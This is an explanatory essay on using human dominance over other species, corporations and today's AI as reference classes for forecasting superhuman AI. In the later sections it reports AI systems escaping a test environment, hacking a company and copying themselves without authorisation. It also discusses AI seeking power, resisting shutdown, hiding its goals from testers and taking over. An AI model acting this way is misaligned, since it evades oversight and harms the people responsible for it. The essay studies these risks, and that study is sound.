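# Human dominance, corporations and today's AI as reference classes for superhuman AI

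## What a reference class is and why superhuman AI is hard to place in one

Superhuman AI means an AI system more capable than the best humans across most cognitive tasks. A chess program does not qualify, because it excels in a single field. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, can do far more than a chess program. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list among its products a new proof about the equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. But nobody has yet seen how superhuman AI would affect the world, so people judge whether humanity would survive it and stay in charge of its own affairs by reasoning from things they take to be similar.

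Superhuman AI is often compared to human dominance over other animals, to corporations and to today's AI. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which tries to turn such comparisons into probabilities, names all three. Humans became far more capable than other animals, and many species lost their habitat or died out as a result. Writers who fear superhuman AI liken humanity's position to that of the animals, while others answer that most species still exist. Corporations can outperform any individual, at least on work that divides well among many employees, as *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, points out. Some people see corporations as a warning about powerful agents that harm others in pursuit of profit, and others as proof that humans can live with and regulate things more capable than themselves. Today's AI systems have the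 advantage, as a comparison, of being AI themselves. Their record of misalignment, the pursuit of ends their makers or users did not intend, alarms some observers, while others are reassured that there has been no global catastrophe so far.

### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year of Friday meetings he asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The answers, including one from the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, centred on two years. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had needed less than seven years.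 The team's own book took eight years.

The team's guesses came from the inside view, which means forecasting from a model of how the particular case works, here the chapters done, the chapters left and a few months for delays. Fox's later answer came from the outside view, which uses the record of similar cases. Those other teams form a reference class, a set of past cases whose record can inform a forecast about a new case assigned to it. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the class, here 40 percent for failure. A forecaster can take the base rate as a prior, the probability before weighing evidence specific to the case, and then adjust it. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, so the adjustment should have made the forecast slightly more pessimistic.

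Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, made this into a general argument about decisions in organisations. People tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, so they anchor their predictions on a plan and a scenario of how it will unfold. The scenario leaves out the illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic snags that nobody could have listed in advance. Each of these is unlikely, but at least one will probably happen in a large project, and the record of finished projects already reflects their effects. Kahneman and Lovallo therefore conclude that, when both views are applied with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

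Suppose a client is about to approve a building at an estimated cost of $10 million. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared estimated and actual costs for 186 building projects. The average overrun was 58 percent after inflation, and 28 percent of the projects ran over by more than half. A client who knows nothing else should therefore expect a cost of $15.8 million, with a more than one-in-four chance of exceeding $15 million. Most clients will do better than the average, because a minority of very large overruns raises it. The client should start from $15.8 million and may then lower it for good drawings and a trusted contractor.

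Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's answer a fluke, and one textbook proves little anyway. Experiments give better support. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes one in which new college students expected, on average, to outperform 84 percent of their peers. The researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and that group's ratings were 20 percent lower. These ratings were still too high, but thinking about the comparison first had removed part of the error, even though the students had known their own scores all along.

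Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, applied the argument to technology, asking whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process behind one innovation instead of checking how long similar ones took. AI forecasters, by contrast, have recently had to move their predictions earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median expert date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart.

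### Analogies and reference classes

Most comparisons with superhuman AI start out as analogies. Someone who argues by analogy sees that a new case resembles a familiar one in some ways and concludes that it shares a further feature of the familiar case. One precedent can be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which Schaumann had seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine would also dull pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it.

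The guess was reasonable because chemical structure plausibly causes both effects. The philosopher Mary Hesse developed this idea into two conditions for a good analogy. The feature being inferred must be causally related, in the familiar case, to the features the two cases share. The new case must also not have been shown to lack the properties involved in that causal relation. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may have inhabitants is weak by this standard. Reid pointed out that they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons, but he didn't show that any of this allows the Earth to support life. Even a sound analogy often establishes only that an idea deserves investigation, and it doesn't give the frequency of an outcome.

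A reference class is a set of past cases used to forecast a new one. In Flyvbjerg's procedure, the forecaster finds such a class, works out how its outcomes were distributed, and then locates the new case in that distribution. The class must be broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for its members to be comparable. The forecaster must also be able to say what belongs to the class without looking at how each case turned out, and must count the same outcome they want to forecast. These last two requirements hardly need stating for construction projects, but they cause much of the trouble with AI.

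"Corporations are like AI" meets none of these requirements. It leaves open whether the class contains every registered firm or only the largest, what period it covers, and what to count. No corporation has wiped out humanity, but a forecaster learns very little about extinction from a count of zero out of several million, since hardly any of those firms had the means to cause it. The analogy becomes a reference class once somebody fixes the membership and picks a countable result, such as the share of the world's assets that corporations own. People can then debate whether it is a good reference class.

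Lists of alarming precedents have a related defect. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pairs thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong with historical cases where a similar pattern did serious harm. Such a list can make a danger concrete and help a reader see how it might develop, but it can't show how often the pattern ends in harm, because it leaves out the harmless cases. A list of feared inventions that turned out fine would be equally unhelpful for estimating this, because it would leave out the harmful ones.

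### One event, many classes

A well-built class still has rivals. Every event belongs to many classes at once, and their records differ, which philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem. Take an invented case. A town has hired a contractor to build a swimming pool, and the council wants to know the chance that it will open more than a year late. The town clerk digs out these records:

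| Reference class | Past projects | More than a year late | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public buildings in the country | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Swimming pools in the country | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Public buildings by this contractor | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Swimming pools by this contractor | 2 | 1 | 50% |

All the records are correct and the new pool belongs in every row, yet the estimates run from 10 to 50 percent. The contractor's own pools are the closest match, but there are only two of them, and one wet winter could have made the difference between 0 and 50 percent. Longer records would not help the clerk choose between the 40 percent for pools and the 10 percent for the contractor, but knowing why projects run late would. Other pools are the better guide if waterproofing and ventilation cause the delays, while the contractor's record is better if the delays come from the way a firm runs its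 sites. So a forecaster who takes the outside view to avoid theorising about causes still ends up theorising about them when choosing the reference class.

In real records, the differences between classes can be even larger. Across 23 types of project, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found average cost overruns ranging from 1 percent for solar farms to 233 percent for nuclear waste stores. A nuclear waste store is also, in a sense, a building, and a planner who classed it as one would expect an overrun of 58 percent.

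Sometimes the reference class that fits best has no members. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) acknowledges that there is no fleet of past fusion power plants from which to estimate the cost of the next one. Cost estimators have begun to use the record of other very large projects instead. This is sensible, since a fusion plant is also a large construction project and its overrun is measured in the same units as theirs.

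Superhuman AI has no such obvious fallback. It would be a new technology and a commercial product, but also a newcomer with abilities beyond those of any species on Earth, and it might resemble an organisation if it consisted of many cooperating systems. The choice of class also depends on how superhuman AI is defined. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence above the abilities of large human organisations, and by that standard every existing corporation falls short of the superintelligence it is meant to represent. With so many classes to choose from, debate easily turns into reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's class with one that suits its own case better. Builders can settle such a dispute by checking which class would have forecast past projects best. Forecasters of advanced AI cannot do that yet because, as Sarma and colleagues note, their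 field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

Project planners tend to think their own projects are too unusual to compare with anything, and superhuman AI can seem that way too. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) treats this "uniqueness bias" as an obstacle to learning, and points out that doctors have made progress on what patients have in common even though every person is unique. How far this lesson applies is disputed, and Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes that have no precedent.

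### Extinction, control of resources and disempowerment

The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of reference class. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that businesses put the machines to work. Arguments about AI risk have a similar problem, because people use words like "catastrophe" and "takeover" for quite different events.

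Human extinction means that no humans are left. AI's share of resources is the fraction of the world's land, energy and capital that AI systems direct. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. Extinction always brings disempowerment, but disempowered people could also live on for centuries, even comfortably, under arrangements they had no power to change. A large AI share of resources need not mean disempowerment, because AI systems might run most of the economy on human instructions. Freitas-Groff allows that a takeover in this sense could even increase human potential. A small share could still be dangerous if it included the weapons.

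Each comparison offers better evidence on some of these outcomes than on others. Biologists can count the species that died out after humans arrived and measure the land that people now use, so the species comparison offers evidence on both extinction and resources. It is less helpful on disempowerment, since other animals had no laws or governments to lose. Corporations and governments hold measurable shares of the world's wealth, and Freitas-Groff uses them to make an estimate for resources only. They may also offer evidence on disempowerment, but a forecaster would need a way to tell when the public has permanently lost control of a company. The record of today's AI consists largely of malfunctions and tasks that it has automated. To estimate the risk of extinction from that record, a forecaster has to extrapolate from incidents that harmed comparatively few people to one that kills eight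 billion. Freitas-Groff tried this and calls the result a "tenuous and poor fit".

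## The view that humanity's effect on other species is the best guide

The second species argument holds that humans could lose control to a more intelligent AI, as other species lost it to humans. It starts from something that has actually happened. One species became far more capable than the rest, and biologists can measure what became of the others. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki entry, sets the argument out in three steps:

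1. Humans dominate other animals, and can drive them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with still better cognitive abilities appears, control will therefore pass from humans to that species, and most of what could have made the future valuable will be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

Most people who use the argument put it more vividly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). A year later Bostrom asked people who expect to switch off a dangerous AI, "why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity, or the Neanderthals?" Bostrom's answer, which AI Impacts quotes, is that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent agent would be much better at this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" is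 the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" among much more intelligent machines. In a 2024 essay on meeting new kinds of minds, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to the premise that advanced AIs would be like a second and more powerful species on Earth, and the conclusion "That's scary." Carlsmith likes the intuition but calls the logic "very far from airtight".

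Step 2 is the weak point because it goes straight from greater ability to loss of control. Richard Ngo, who named the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), lists the conditions that have to hold: people build AIs much more intelligent than humans, these AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals, the goals are misaligned with human ones, and the AIs then gain control of humanity's future. Ngo sees a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. What happened to gorillas and mammoths is relevant only to the last of these conditions. It shows that a more intelligent agent can end up in control when goals conflict, but not that AI developers will build agents whose goals conflict with human ones.

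The argument also doesn't require an AI that hates people. A farmer who drains a marsh to plant wheat usually has nothing against frogs, but the frogs die because the farmer takes the ground they need. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect humanity to die for much the same reason, because a superintelligent AI would have other uses for the Earth's matter and energy. The argument does require a conflict over resources as well as indifference, because indifference alone does no harm. Humans are also indifferent to most deep-sea creatures, and have so far left many of them alone because nobody had a use for the places where they live.

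### Extinctions, land and biomass

The worst losses among large animals began long before farming. The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky estimated in 2008 that half of all mammal species heavier than 44 kilograms, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, while humans spread over most of the world. *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction* (Lister, 2011) compares this with the great mass extinctions. An estimated 90 percent of species on land and in the sea disappeared in the Late Permian, and 75 percent at the end of the Cretaceous, whereas the recent event affected only large mammals.

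The last ice age peaked and ended in the same period, so timing alone does not prove that humans were responsible. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues tested both explanations with country-level data in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014). They included every mammal species of at least 10 kilograms that vanished from the world or from a continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The severity of the losses closely followed the spread of humans and their relatives. Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues also concluded that climate change was not responsible for the Australian extinctions in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (2016). Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues reached the same conclusion about climate in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024), a review of the evidence worldwide.

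The species that survived offer a further test. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed the population histories of 139 large living species from traces in their DNA. Of these species, 91 percent declined, the largest most of all, even though the loss of competitors might have helped them. The declines became widespread on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, a pattern that human expansion explains better than climate does. Bergman and colleagues estimate that the combined weight of all large animals fell by 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years.

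These studies are less independent than they look, because Svenning also worked on the 2014 test and Bergman on the 2024 review. Sandom and colleagues described the relative importance of humans and climate as controversial, and a changing climate may well have killed off herds that hunters had already reduced. If so, the figure of one half overstates humans' effect on large mammals, and a base rate for AI taken from it should be lower.

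Humans have since taken over much of the land. Livestock production alone occupies more than a quarter of the Earth's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of all mammal biomass. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title even though its estimate for wild land animals is uncertain by a factor of about three.

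The total weight of large land mammals, counting people and their livestock, has risen from about 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon before the extinctions to about 0.17 billion today, according to a widely cited comparison discussed in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*. The earlier figure is uncertain because Barnosky, who produced it, had to choose the inputs that seemed most reasonable, and past herds may have been larger. If they were, the total has grown less than people think, but wild animals have declined even more.

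Biologists also disagree about the total mass of present-day wild mammals. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject a rival estimate of 55 million tonnes for 158 species as unreasonably high. Ten of those species account for about 85 percent of the estimate. The dispute hardly matters for the comparison with AI, because even the rejected figure is small. Carbon makes up roughly 15 percent of a mammal's live weight, so 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon corresponds to about 1.1 billion tonnes of living animals, which is 20 times the rejected figure.

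### Survival on human terms

Most species still exist, and some, such as cattle, pigs and chickens, are more numerous than ever. But people decide which of these animals breed, where they live and when they die. Wild gorillas depend on people to leave their forests standing. The record is therefore much better evidence that humans would lose control to superhuman AI than that they would go extinct. A forecaster who counts only extinctions will miss how much control humans have over the species that survive.

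Gorillas had no governments to lose, however. The Neanderthals Bostrom mentioned are a closer match for humanity because they made tools and used fire. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, some thousands of years after modern humans reached Europe, and researchers still argue about the cause. Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and many people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA, so even in this case one species did not simply replace another.

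Estimating the probability of human extinction from this record requires deciding which animals humans resemble. Most adults weigh more than 44 kilograms, and humans breed slowly, as mammoths did, which supports the estimate of one half. But humans number eight billion, far more than mammoths ever did, and hunters killed mammoths for meat, which is an unlikely motive for an AI. The share of all species that has gone extinct is also far smaller than the share of large mammals. A forecaster could defend using either class, and the two would give very different probabilities.

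### Only one species has ever dominated

More intelligent animals don't generally have power over less intelligent ones, as they should if intelligence explains dominance. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants, which are far more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense. Even human control over other species has limits. For example, it is hard to rid a city of rats.

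Humans are the only member of the class of dominant species, and the many species they have dominated don't make that sample any larger. Mammoths, moas and dodos are evidence of how one species treated others, but they can't show how often a newcomer with superior intelligence takes over, because there has been only one such newcomer.

How much this weakens the argument depends on why humans are the exception. Perhaps intelligence is one useful trait among many, like good eyesight, until it crosses a threshold that lets a species plan far ahead and remake its surroundings. Chimpanzees and elephants would then not be counterexamples, since they never reached the threshold. But humans have already crossed it, so the gap between superhuman AI and humans would not be like the gap between humans and gorillas. Anyone making the argument would still have to show that a further lead matters as much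 as crossing the threshold did. Another explanation, which AI Impacts lists among its counterarguments, is that humans owe their position more to shared culture than to individual intelligence, in which case an AI would have to outdo a civilisation and not just a person.

"Cognitive abilities" is also a loose term, since a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. Ngo therefore specifies the abilities that humans use to maintain and exert their control over the world. Carlsmith similarly lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. An AI that outperformed people at these would be in a position to gain power, regardless of how other species, such as elephants and moths, relate to each other. This is a better argument, but its support comes much less from the animal record and more from what such skills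 can achieve in a modern society.

### Whether an AI would want to dominate

Even an AI that could take control might not want to. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* observes that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and that it tends to produce creatures that destroy their rivals when they can get away with it. Engineers, by contrast, build AI, and intelligence by itself does not determine what a creature wants. *Instrumental succession* (2026) likewise finds an anthropomorphic bias in much speculation about AI, because evolution has tied the goals of living things to reproduction in a way that has no counterpart in engineered systems. If this is right, humanity is a poor model for an AI's goals, which are the most important part of the comparison.

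One reply is that an AI could seek power without inherited ambition, because resources help with almost any goal. An AI asked to find a cure for a disease could test more compounds if it had more computers and laboratories, and it couldn't test any if it were shut down. If it plans well, it therefore has a reason to gather resources and keep itself running, although nobody gave it either aim. Carlsmith argues that suitably capable planners will by default have such incentives to gain and keep power, and that this would make them unlike other dangers from technology, such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not act to spread itself.

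Power would be useful to an AI, but that doesn't mean the AI would seize it. Nearly every accountant would find more money useful, but very few embezzle, because they have scruples and modest ambitions and know that embezzlers risk punishment. An AI might have scruples too if its training went well. The reply answers the claim that only evolved creatures could have a motive for taking control, but it leaves open how strong the motive would be and what would oppose it.

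In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that AI systems have goals of the relevant kind. He argues that evolved creatures have a deep impulse to stay alive and drives that persist across situations, while an AI's so-called goal is a narrow target that depends on context. A language model that nobody prompts will sit there "until the end of time". This describes a chatbot better than it describes the AI agents now in use, which can work for hours on a single instruction. One reader of the essay cited OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the reader's account, the models had no malice and were simply very good at optimising. The case reveals no survival instinct, but an AI can do harm in pursuit of a task without one.

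The other reply is that AI may undergo natural selection after all. As Boudry and Friederich explain, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA. Members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit the differences. AI systems arguably meet all three. Companies release different models, customers keep some and abandon others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into the next generation. If systems that gather resources and evade restrictions do best, they could become common even if no developer wants them.

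Boudry and Friederich accept the conditions but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people stop aggressive dogs from breeding. They argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, and that selection among AI systems is not blind so long as people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Commercial pressure doesn't have to reduce safety either. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that a domesticated AI must be safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree that AI systems that "went feral", escaping human control and copying themselves, could evolve to be very dangerous.

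The biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios humans set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. They have less confidence than Boudry in the breeder's control, and they think the ecosystem scenario is closer. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026) they argue that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security holes to copy themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues concede that none of this resulted from evolution, but self-copying would allow evolution outside human control to begin. Steels adds, in a press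 release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that the potential speed of such evolution is "deeply alarming", since AI systems could pass on improvements they had acquired or designed, without waiting for lucky mutations.

Boudry answers that breeders successfully selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Unlike a dog, though, an AI might work out what its breeder was looking for, and could then behave well only while the selection lasted. Boudry and Friederich find this possibility nearly circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. But an AI that wanted resources for an assigned goal could hide this from its testers even if natural selection had never shaped it. Humans have also domesticated only animals less intelligent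 than themselves, so their success with dogs is weak evidence about breeding something more intelligent than the breeder.

### Design and cooperation

Carlsmith considers people's control over AI development a more important problem for the comparison than the case of chimpanzees and mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. They can test a system before releasing it, examine its inner workings for signs of trouble, retrain it, or decide not to build it. No other species had such control over humans, so a forecast based only on humanity's effect on other species will be too pessimistic to the extent that people use that control well.

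Carlsmith notes that whether they will is a separate question. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow shaped human motives. In one story, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, as the ants would wish, but they never study disease and can do nothing when an infection destroys the colonies. In another, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm millions of them and release them beside the ants' nests to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms because they could not conceive of one.

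Conitzer admits that the analogy doesn't help explain how AI comes into being, and uses it only to ask what successful control would look like. The analogy is most worrying if the gap between AI and humans is like the gap between humans and ants. But an AI could be superhuman with a much smaller gap, and people could then understand many of its plans, at least with some explanation, and object to them.

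The second species argument also focuses on one of several ways species relate to each other. Beekeepers, for example, house and protect bees, which pollinate crops. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and usually leave the young monkeys alone, though these would be easy prey. Carlsmith regrets that the argument presents a new kind of mind mainly as a threat. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, raises the possibility of a much closer union, in which humans and AI come to depend on each other so completely that they form a single evolutionary individual. It compares this to the origin of complex cells.

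Language might make cooperation between people and AI easier than it has been between any two species so far. Katja Grace, the AI Impacts entry's main author, argued in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that people would have plenty of work for ants if they could explain what they wanted done. People and AI systems can already explain things to each other, so they could agree on how to divide labour or territory, which gorillas cannot do with logging companies.

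Cooperation would not necessarily leave people in control. A dairy cow gets food, shelter and protection from wolves, but the farmer is in control. Cooperation also tends to last only while each side supplies something the other can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Humans might have little to offer an AI that did most cognitive work better than them and had robots for physical work. Horses flourished for thousands of years by working for people, but farmers bred far fewer of them once tractors and lorries could do the same work at lower cost.

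## The view that corporations are the best guide

People have already built things more capable than any single person. A large carmaker can design, produce and sell millions of cars a year, and people founded it and gave it its purpose. People will also build AI systems and try to choose their goals. In that respect AI resembles a corporation more closely than a rival species, since gorillas did not build the humans who came to control them. Corporations also provide millions of examples, whereas only one species has ever dominated the rest.

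### What makes a corporation an artificial agent

The law has treated corporations as agents for centuries. Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the 1790s, described a corporation as many individuals "united into one body" that can own property, take on obligations, sue and be sued, and outlast its members. Since 1844, people in Britain have been able to create a corporation by registering it and paying a fee. The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) recounted this history in a keynote.

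Because legal status alone doesn't make anything intelligent, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, uses a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A supermarket chain fits this definition. It perceives through its tills and stock counts, and acts by ordering goods, changing prices and hiring staff. Kuipers writes that some of a company's knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its employees. Employees also do much of its reasoning, as when one person proposes a decision and others check it against the company's goals before the company acts.

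Kuipers acknowledges that a tiny firm has no purposes apart from its owner's, but he argues that large companies do, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, the political theorist David Runciman says this was "a bit like him being fired by Chat GPT". Altman returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

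These dismissals show that no single person controls a large company. They are weaker evidence that the company has a goal of its own, since in both cases a group of people outvoted one person. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives a better example in his Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He writes that Facebook's employees know their users enjoy seeing friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Its conduct can therefore differ from what most of its employees would choose.

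Kuipers does not conclude that a corporation is a person. A corporation probably isn't conscious, so it can't feel shame or guilt, the feelings through which social pressure largely works on people. It also depends on individuals such as Steve Jobs for imagination.

Whether a corporation is superhuman depends on the kind of ability in question. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* divides the possibilities into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, compares corporations with each of them:

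| Form of superintelligence | What it can do | How corporations compare |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Think as a human does, but much faster | However many programmers they hire, they can't write an operating system in a minute |
| Collective | Combine many smaller minds into a far more capable whole | They can engineer a whole phone down to its smallest component, or run thousands of coffee shops |
| Quality | Do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice | Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity |

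Adding people to a task often saves little time. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Organisations are also often slower than their members. A shop assistant at Target, an American chain, can react immediately to someone stealing chewing gum, while the company may have spent months working out the procedures and incentives that put the assistant there.

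Bostrom does not class corporations as superintelligent. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which rules companies out. He reserves even the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's organisations. A corporation can serve as a model for AI that outperforms people through numbers and organisation, but it offers little guidance on AI that thinks much faster or better than anyone alive.

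### Corporations as a warning

Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn all the metal in the solar system into them. He sees Tesla as a battery maximiser and SpaceX as maximising the cargo it puts into orbit. Like every company, both also need revenue, because a firm that makes no money goes bust or a bigger one buys it. The same reasoning leads people to expect a capable AI to gather resources whatever its final goal, and corporations seem to confirm it.

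Corporations pursue money, but this doesn't clearly show that planning leads them to do so. Competition removes the companies that neglect money, so the survivors would tend to pursue it even if planning had nothing to do with it. Kuipers himself notes that Darwinian selection gives corporations a drive to survive, while a robot that people have designed may or may not have one.

The picture of a single fixed goal is also too simple. In 1919 a Michigan court told Ford's directors that they could choose how to make a profit for the shareholders but could not replace profit with another goal. Kuipers nevertheless concludes from later cases and legal scholarship that directors may consider workers, customers and the environment if they can show that doing so serves the shareholders' long-term interests. For example, a company with coastal property could justify spending money on climate change.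 Stross also grants that real corporations have several aims at once, including those of whoever is currently in charge.

Most companies make money by selling people things they want, but some also try to change the rules in their favour. Stross's main example is the car. Carmakers depend on roads, fuel and laws that keep pedestrians out of the way, so they and related industries have lobbied for all three. Stross describes the result as an ecosystem that kills about 1.25 million people a year, a figure he takes from the World Health Organization.

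That figure counts deaths in road accidents worldwide, including those caused by drunk drivers and icy roads, so companies are responsible for only part of it. It excludes deaths from exhaust fumes and doesn't subtract the lives that ambulances save. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the profit motive, since cars from state-owned factories crash too. But it does show that a legal and popular product can kill on the scale of a major war, year after year, although nobody who makes it wants anyone to die.

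In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, starts from a similar thought experiment, Elon Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to wonder how an AI could be so clever and yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea, until he realised that corporations already behave this way. The people in charge are capable of asking that question, but the market doesn't reward them for it. Chiang finds it ironic that technologists hope to align superintelligent AI with human goals when society did nothing to align Facebook and Amazon with the public good. The newspaper columnist John Naughton likewise thinks that people already live under powerful artificial agents whose goals differ from theirs.

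Chiang and Stross are alarmed about corporations, but not about superhuman AI. Chiang thinks that Silicon Valley has projected its own ruthlessness onto imaginary machines, and Stross dismisses the expectation of self-improving AI as a religion in disguise. Alexander objects that the resemblance between AI and corporations doesn't show that superhuman AI will never exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that they will never be built. One of the blog's readers replied that Chiang's essay was about capitalism and didn't argue that AI is safe. If so, the essay gives people more reason to worry about AI, because a society that can't align its companies may not do better with something smarter.

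Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, describes modern states and corporations as superhuman machines that people built for their own convenience. He credits them with helping to produce explosive economic growth and more than double life expectancy, and blames them for global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage. He thinks they could still kill everyone, even though they haven't yet. He also raises the possibility that states, corporations and AI systems will cooperate with one another and leave people out. Until now, states and corporations have needed people to do their work, but Kuipers can already imagine a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders.

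Kuipers sees the danger in such a world as subjugation rather than extinction. He writes that humans are no more at risk of extinction than "the chicken or the dairy cow." He thinks even subjugation is avoidable, and rates the risk of robots taking over the world as very small.

Quiet Babylon's short 2013 essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* explains how a good record could mislead. For a long time, pursuing profit was close to, but not the same as, pursuing human welfare, because companies made money by giving customers new products and better lives. Once companies were powerful enough, they may have found it easier to reshape the world to suit themselves. The essay admits that its thoughts are hasty and need about a million caveats, and it doesn't measure whether or when this change happened. Still, it describes a pattern that people fear in AI, where a system behaves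 well only as long as it lacks the power to do otherwise.

All these writers blame the corporation itself. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Futurismic quotes in answer to Stross, blames individuals instead. He points to the financial crisis, in which greedy people used firms such as Lehman and AIG to enrich themselves and often ruined the firms. A company whose managers loot it is hardly pursuing its own goals. Anyone who counts this harm as evidence about artificial agents, rather than about human greed, will overestimate how dangerous those agents are.

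### Corporations as a reassurance

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations to test the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. She sets that argument out in three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
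3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it.

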